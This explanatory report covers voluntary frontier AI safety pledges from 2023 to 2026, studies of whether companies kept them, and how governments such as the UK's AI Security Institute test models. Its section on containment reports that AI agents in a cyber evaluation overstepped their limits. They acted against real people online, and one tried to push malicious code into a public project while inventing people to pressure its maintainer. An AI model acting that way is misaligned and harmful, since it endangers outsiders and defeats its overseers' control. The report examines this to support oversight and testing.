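# What governments need to act on voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

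## What have AI companies pledged to governments, and what must a government do to act on it?

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are public promises that AI developers have made to governments since 2023 and that no law compels them to keep. They cover how a company tests new systems before release and protects them from theft, what it tells the public and the authorities, and when it would hold a system back. Governments also made some promises. A company's pledge changes little unless a government can find out whether the company kept it and respond if it did not.

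A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because one such model can draft a letter, write software and explain a laboratory procedure, its developer cannot identify its dangers from a list of intended uses and has to test for them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing means running evaluations before the public release. Testers spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, for example with tools, better prompts and more computing time. If they do too little elicitation, they may report that a model cannot do something that users get it to do soon after release.

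In a safety framework, a company publishes which risks it measures, which levels it treats as intolerable and what it does before a model reaches them. A government that wants to test a model itself usually needs an access agreement, in which the developer agrees to the testing and its terms. It can also rely on an outside evaluator, a non-government organisation that is independent of the developer and tests models or audits safety practices.

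State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, through staff, money, information, organisation and authority. If a minister announces that the government will test frontier models, for example, capacity determines whether, six months later, its staff have the access, computers and skill to run the tests, and whether senior officials act on the results. The public bodies that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and its code of practice. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026.

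### The pledges, from 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 President Biden's administration announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (SSTI). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models before major public releases, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to find faults. They would share information about dangers with one another and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do. They would also research societal risks and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

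The items that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The drafters gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier, so a new model that only equalled GPT-4 was not covered. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. No company promised in any of the eight items to let a government test a model. The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some items called for outside oversight without any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

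Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a bridge to government action. These companies agreed to a new text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which resembles the earlier one but differs in ways that matter for checking compliance. It covers models more powerful than the company's own best model, regardless of what the rest of the industry has built. Red-teamers need to consider the listed dangers only where they are relevant to the model's capabilities and use. Information sharing has to be consistent with the company's contracts. An official checking in 2024 whether a model was covered would have needed to know which version its developer had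 agreed to.

Government testing came onto the agenda that November at the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government (2023) announced that both governments and developers had a part in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for harms to national security, safety and society. The governments accepted a role in seeing that external testing happens, which the UK government presented as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models to the companies alone. They also shared an ambition to invest in public testing capacity, pass results to other countries where relevant and work towards common standards. All of this was a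 chair's summary of what those present had "recognised", which is weaker than a signed undertaking.

The most specific promises date from 21 May 2024, when the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to them. Nine are based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

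Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the commitments in eight numbered paragraphs. The companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it. They will identify thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and describe how they will keep risks within them. They will assign staff and resources to this work, publish how they are carrying it out, and explain how outsiders take part, if at all. Under Paragraph IV, the strongest commitment, a company will continue to develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no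 mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

The wording is firm about what companies do but loose about what governments get. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and three of those uses concern outside scrutiny: whether a company considers the results of external evaluations, including any by its home government; whether that government has a say in the thresholds; and whether it receives details withheld from the public. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered. The United States is home government to nine of the original sixteen companies, while the United Kingdom, which had done most to bring the pledges about, is home government to none.

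The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, including the point at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, such a model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers aimed to draw up proposals with companies, researchers and civil society for discussion in France. They also listed factors that might form part of an assessment, such as a model's capabilities, its safeguards and where it is used, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* found that the statement lacked specifics. China attended but is not on the list of signatories, although the Chinese company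 Zhipu.ai had signed the companies' pledge.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* gives the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the pledges of both 2023 and 2024, did not sign. The core of the Accord is four layers of controls and audits for each company:

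1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they act as intended, during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls should also keep models from hacking into technical systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
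4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

None of the four layers includes a government body or a threshold at which a company would stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not set up a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method. On legislation, they said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

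### Four tests from foreign-investment law

Two days after the signing, Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), measured the Accord against CFIUS's standard in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS examines foreign investments in US businesses for national security risks. It can let a deal proceed under a mitigation agreement, whose conditions must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. According to a Department of Justice official, applying these tests means asking whether an agreement is likely to be effective in practice given what the parties want, whether anyone can verify compliance, and whether the government can monitor the terms and, if necessary, enforce them.

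The tests are fairly easy to distinguish when applied to an AI pledge. A pledge is effective if keeping it would lower the risk. It is verifiable if an outsider could establish whether the company kept it, and monitorable if an outsider could keep checking as models and safeguards change. It is enforceable if the government can impose consequences for a breach.

Martin concludes that the Accord contains sensible ideas but leaves others to do the work of meeting the tests. He bases this partly on its wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and he says a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show them to be false. He finds "will" only where the companies undertake to meet regularly to set standards. This reading is a little harsh, since the signatories also describe their companies as "committed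 to doing this" in the closing lines. But a commitment to have controls, without stating what they must achieve, still gives a checker little to measure compliance against.

His other argument, about effectiveness, is that a company will move staff and computing power towards safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. The Accord does not change that calculation for Anthropic or its rivals. Anthropic lost $8 billion on operations in 2025 while its revenue rose more than tenfold to $4.6 billion, according to figures Martin takes from press reports of a leaked share prospectus.

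The comparison with CFIUS is limited because CFIUS negotiates with companies that need its clearance, while a voluntary pledge fails the fourth test almost by definition. The comparison is most useful for the other three tests, because it shows how much monitoring is involved when a government intends to check an agreement. According to CFIUS, its monitoring agencies inspect sites, read regular reports, investigate possible violations and use third-party auditors. A company under an agreement often has to appoint a security officer, who must be available to meet officials without other company representatives present. The Accord's internal team and outside auditor resemble the security officer and third-party auditors, except that they report to the company's board and have no obligations to the government.

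### Following one promise through

Suppose a company that has agreed to the Seoul commitments is preparing to release a model. Its framework sets a threshold at a model giving a person without scientific training substantial help towards making a biological weapon. An official in the company's home government wants to know whether the release would break the promise in paragraph IV.

Under the pledge, the company itself sets a tolerable level of risk, *T*, chooses safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains with them in place, *R*. It promises not to develop or deploy the model if no available safeguards can bring *R* below *T*. An official can read *T* in the company's published framework but has to find out what the safeguards and *R* are.

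To check whether a company has kept its promise, a government must first learn that the model exists. The promise covers development as well as deployment, so a company could break it months before announcing the model. The government then needs the company's risk assessment for the model, the test results behind it, and the version of the framework that applied when the company made its decision. The version matters because the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they publish the change and the reasons. A company that raised its threshold in March and released a model above the old level in April would have kept its promise as amended, and an official would need the earlier version to see what had happened. Access to unpublished documents depends on the company's goodwill. Under paragraph VII, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or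 reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, and it should share such details with its home government only "as appropriate". Officials in other countries where people will use the model have a weaker claim to these details.

Once the official has the papers, they have to work out what "substantial help" means, including whether the help is compared with a search engine or a textbook, and how many of the steps between an idea and a weapon it covers. The signatories may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment setting, so two companies with similar wording may be measuring different things. Turning that wording into something observable takes someone who knows the biology and someone who knows how language models fail. The companies did accept that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed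 a threshold, so the official has fair grounds to send a vague one back. The shared thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul would have given the official a public standard to compare against.

The next step is testing, and the promise calls for two kinds of tests. One measures what the model can do with its safeguards off, and the other measures how much of that a determined user can still get with them on. The first requires a version of the model that the public never sees, so testers need an access agreement early enough to deliver results before the release. Getting dangerous help from the model shows that it has the capability, but a failure to get any could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the testers' elicitation fell short, so the official needs to know how hard they tried.

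Even a good test covers only the copy of the model that the testers had. The official has to use records, interviews and inspections to find out whether the company released that same model with the same safeguards, and whether it went on training a model that it had itself judged too dangerous. Incidents after release also provide evidence. If users defeat the safeguards or a thief takes the weights, the company's estimate of *R* may have been too low. The eight Seoul paragraphs do not expressly require companies to tell a government about such incidents. The 2023 White House text comes closer, because companies promised in it to work towards sharing information with governments about attempts to get round safeguards.

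Suppose the company puts the remaining risk just below the threshold and the government's testers put it just above. The company has probably not broken its promise, because the wording makes further deployment depend on the company's own assessment. If it made an honest mistake, it has kept to the letter of paragraph IV while releasing the kind of model the paragraph is meant to keep off the market. The official therefore has to make separate findings about the company's conduct and about the danger, and the danger may call for action even if the finding on conduct is favourable. Somebody in government must have the job of making these findings in time and to a known standard of evidence. Even well-established bodies struggle with this. In 2024 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that CFIUS, despite its legal powers, had no documented committee-wide process for deciding on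 enforcement. Officials told the auditors that this gap had made it harder to respond to certain violations.

Finally, officials need a way to act on what they find. A government can ask the company for a delay or stronger safeguards, warn other governments, tell the public, or issue an order if a statute allows it. The Seoul text specifies no consequence for a breach. In June 2026, Trump issued an order setting up voluntary government review of frontier models before release. A critic in Just Security objected that a voluntary regime cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". The critic is right that such a regime cannot stop an unwilling developer from releasing a model. The objection applies less to the earlier stages, because officials learn more when a company lets testers in, and they can then warn hospitals, banks or allies without anyone's permission.

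### The functions of government that follow

The example calls for six kinds of work. The pledges support some of them much better than others.

| Function | Question for the official | What the pledges offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading frameworks | What did the company promise, and in which version? | Published frameworks and public notice of changes (Seoul) |
| Testing | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | A recognised role for governments (Bletchley); companies consider outside results "as appropriate" (Seoul) |
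| Checking conduct | Did the company do what its framework says? | Confidential details "as appropriate" (Seoul); auditors who report to the board (the Accord) |
| Receiving incident reports | What has gone wrong since? | Work towards sharing information on attempts to defeat safeguards (White House, 2023) |
| Deciding | Does the evidence show a breach, a danger or both? | A plan for shared thresholds (ministers at Seoul) |
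| Responding | What happens now? | No stated consequence |

One office does not have to do all six. The Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, designates at least one other agency with an interest in the deal to negotiate, monitor and enforce each mitigation agreement, so that the people checking compliance know the field. A government could likewise leave testing to a technical institute and give the decision and the response to a ministry or regulator with legal powers. The institute would then have to give that body its findings in a usable form, early enough for it to act before the release.

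## Have companies and governments kept their pledges, and who checked?

Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from academics and non-profit groups that compared the pledges with the documents companies published. The largest developers did much of what they promised in public view. But eight of the twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments did not publish the safety framework they promised, and four leading developers have since loosened their promises to stop. Governments have done less, both to keep their own promises and to check whether companies kept theirs.

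### The White House pledges of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the pledges.

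The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect the first group's business practices were already closer to the pledges. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

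Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Companies that make no such models got the points automatically, which raised the average, but the eight that do make them averaged 84%. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they also have commercial reasons to advertise. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

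A zero means the researchers found insufficient public evidence. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The 17% is therefore a fair estimate of how much an outsider can confirm about the security of companies' model weights, but not of how well the companies protect them. Wang and colleagues add that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

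The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest Seoul commitment to check, since anyone can see whether the document exists. The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish one. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component. It gave six companies an F and none higher than a B-.

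METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published policies by March in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Four more companies had joined the pledge by then, for a total of twenty, and later lists still show twelve published policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR lists neither among the published policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to honour the commitment. Three of them are Chinese, but the others are from the United States, France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea.

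xAI published its final version in August 2025, six months late. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI had included specific capability thresholds in its draft and took them out of the final text. In between it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. It also released that model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. An official who read only the final framework would not know that there had ever been a threshold for Grok 4 to cross.

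Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, also made the most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median total was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Any company could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing passage on each criterion.

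These percentages do not show how far a company has complied with the Seoul text, because the researchers chose a standard that no AI company had yet met. A framework could satisfy all eight Seoul paragraphs and still score poorly. But some of the gaps do bear on the pledge. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. That falls short of the checkable thresholds the signatories had agreed to. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit, so it is unclear who inside them would notice a breach.

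The most recent scoring is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The index found that Mistral and Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai, had still not published a framework. The table shows its framework grades beside the results of the two earlier studies.

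| Company | White House pledges, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
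| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not a signatory | None published | D- |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | None published | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest in all three columns, although the last two are not fully independent, because the institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. Below them, a company's rank depends on what the assessors count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, which covered only frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also counts research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

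The assessors also have their own views or ties to the companies they rate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its ranking.

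Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Anyone can download its model weights, so businesses using them can add the safety controls they need, and the company sees open scrutiny as a check on a few firms deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. This objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it agreed to publish, because the Seoul text makes no exception for open models.

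### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the timing of safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Fuller test results followed at the end of the month. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models, and had promised at Seoul to be open about how it carried out its framework. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

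In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The dispute was partly over whether AISI had received Gemini 2.5 before the public did. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5, but it did not say when AISI did so.

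Google's defence fits the pledge's wording better than its purpose. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text sets no date by which companies must publish their test results or give outside testers a model. It also leaves open whether an experimental release counts as deployment. But people were using the model for weeks before anyone outside Google could read its safety results. To avoid a repeat, a government would need to set written dates for when its testers receive a model and when the developer publishes the documentation.

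### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. Under the earlier policy, the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Semafor reported that under version 3.0 it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the new position as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do, and one of them said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

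Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on and set the pace. It replaced the old promise with published safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them. A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on terms each could verify. According to the institute, neither company had defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

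The argument about competitors may well be right. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, users would move to other models and the danger would remain. But Anthropic could have used the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise, and it would excuse almost any company from almost any unilateral pledge. The new rule is also harder to check. Besides knowing about Anthropic's model and its safeguards, which the old rule also required, an official has to establish how far ahead Anthropic is, and that depends on unreleased models at other companies.

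It is less clear whether the change broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the commitments require. But paragraph IV, the promise to hold back a model that is too risky, has no exception for a company in a close race. Anthropic would therefore break that promise if it relied on the new condition to go ahead with such a model.

The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped similar pledges. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Frequent revision makes such changes easy to miss. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Stelling and colleagues found that without a log of changes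 and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise.

### What governments did with their own promises

The declaration of the Paris summit, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, contained none of the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. Governments do not appear to have agreed on any since. They had promised only to develop proposals, so some of that work may exist unpublished, but companies still have no common government position on which level of risk is intolerable. This is partly why the thresholds that SaferAI found in the companies' frameworks are vague.

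There is better evidence on how the US government has carried out its own AI rules, though it predates the current pledges. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined two executive orders and a statute from 2019 and 2020 that required federal agencies to, among other things, plan for AI regulation and publish lists of their own AI uses. The researchers checked 45 legal requirements against public sources and could confirm implementation of fewer than 40%. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had published no list of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. As with the studies of companies, an agency may have done the work without publishing it, but the law often required publication itself.

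Later audits by the GAO, which has access to agencies' internal records, found mixed compliance. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had disclosed AI uses, about 1,200 in all, but that 15 of the 20 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. In September 2024 it found that agencies had met all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it reviewed from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Those requirements had short deadlines and named a responsible office, which probably helped. They were also easier to carry out than testing a frontier model, since an agency can set up a committee or a hiring task force with the staff it already has.

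### What outsiders can see

Every study of the companies relies mainly on the frameworks, model cards, research papers and blog posts that the companies chose to publish. The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the nine companies, and five answered. Anthropic and Meta reported in the survey that they had fully implemented most of the measures in their frameworks. The institute could not verify such claims and had to assume that official statements were true.

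Outsiders cannot see some of the most important facts. They rarely learn how well a company protects its model weights, so the institute left that out of its grading and graded how companies test their models for cyber risks instead. They also see little of how a company uses a model internally before release. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing relates to internal use, and it reported that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. A model dangerous enough to steal secrets or sabotage research would pose that danger from the start of internal use. Outsiders also cannot check the promise not to develop a model at all, because there would be no model to inspect if the company kept its promise, and it would have no reason to disclose a breach.

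A high score for publication is therefore weak evidence that a company followed its own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that their scores could be misleading because a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their criteria also cover only whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for having thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit even if it chooses an auditor with little expertise.

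A check that relies on public documents can also understate compliance. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies give the AI Office a safety framework, so the office may have a framework from Mistral that the public has not seen.

Governments are better placed than academics to close this gap, because some have agreements with the companies and a few have legal powers. Yet no government appears to have published a systematic check of whether companies kept the White House or Seoul pledges. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them. The UK government's page for the Seoul pledges lists no compliance check among its updates. AISI came closest with an analysis of the elements that company frameworks share, but it did not score the frameworks. The *International AI Safety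 Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments, found that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits.

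## How does a government test a frontier model?

A government with an access agreement can examine a model itself instead of relying on what its developer publishes. Its staff set the model a task, record what it does, repeat the attempt and compare the result with what people can do. For example, in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's computer network, on Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic. AISI does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, so its results matter only if a developer or another part of government acts on them.

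### Negotiating access

Developers give AISI their models before release under voluntary agreements. In the United States, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that cover testing before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. With full safeguards in place, a tester who asks for help with an attack may learn only that the model refuses.

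The agreement must also specify which version the testers get, because a developer may keep training a model while outsiders test it. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, copies saved at different points in its development. Some people argued the model was no better at cyber tasks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces part of the disagreement to tests of the earlier, weaker checkpoint. A government therefore needs a negotiator with enough technical knowledge to ask for a named version, a usage allowance large enough for long runs, and notice of any later version.

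Some tests also need a secure facility where staff with security clearance can run the model, because testers may have to compare its answer about a weapon with classified information to judge whether the answer is correct. The US agreements provide for testing in classified environments. They also let specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

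A voluntary agreement does not guarantee that a government can test a developer's next model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

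### Choosing the risks

No institute has time to test everything a general-purpose model can do. AISI's research areas include cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, and human influence. It also studies whether a model could copy itself or evade control. CAISI concentrates on national security, including cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons.

To turn a broad area of risk into a test, officials have to decide who might cause the harm and what that person lacks. The Last Ones starts from an attacker who has already got into a small company's network but lacks the skill and patience to take it over. A test for biological weapons might start from someone who has a laboratory but no training. These choices require people who know how real attackers operate, and those people often work in other parts of government. AISI, for example, consults the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC),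 which advises British organisations on cyber defence.

### Building the tasks

AISI's simplest cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Software can check the answer, so testers can run hundreds of attempts without marking them by hand. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

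To test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack, testers need a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model can work for hours. One such range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Counting completed steps shows differences between models that a pass-or-fail score would miss if both failed to finish. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16.

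A realistic range takes months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. The builders left no deliberate way into Zero Energy, whereas they had planted weaknesses in The Last Ones for a model to find.

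AISI runs its tests with Inspect, a program it wrote and released as open-source software in April 2024. Inspect manages the prompts and long exchanges with the model, gives the model tools such as a command line, and scores the results. It can have a second model mark the answers when no automatic check exists. Other governments can use Inspect for free, which makes it easier for them to repeat a test in the same way. AISI has also published dozens of ready-made evaluations.

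Pozniak and Sania (2026) note in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that test questions can leak into the data on which developers train their models. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers, so an institute that publishes tasks also needs some that it keeps private. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, announced a platform in July 2026 that will grade models with exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

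### Containing the model during the test

Many tests now involve agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. AISI runs agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers isolated from the rest of AISI's systems. This isolation proved insufficient in the summer of 2026, because the danger was to people outside AISI.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August that agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI had run the evaluation 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented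 people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full ability. Evaluators commonly did both at the time. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

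AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. General monitoring of AISI's network caught the activity, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. Across all models, 10 of 122 runs included at least one unsanctioned action, but the rate was higher for Mythos 5, the most capable model, at nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

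A government that tests dangerous capabilities therefore needs its own containment and monitoring, even if the developer has trained the model to behave well. This means controls on each connection to the outside world, software that can block an action during a run, and staff with the authority to stop the test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests that year.

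### Getting the model to show its full ability

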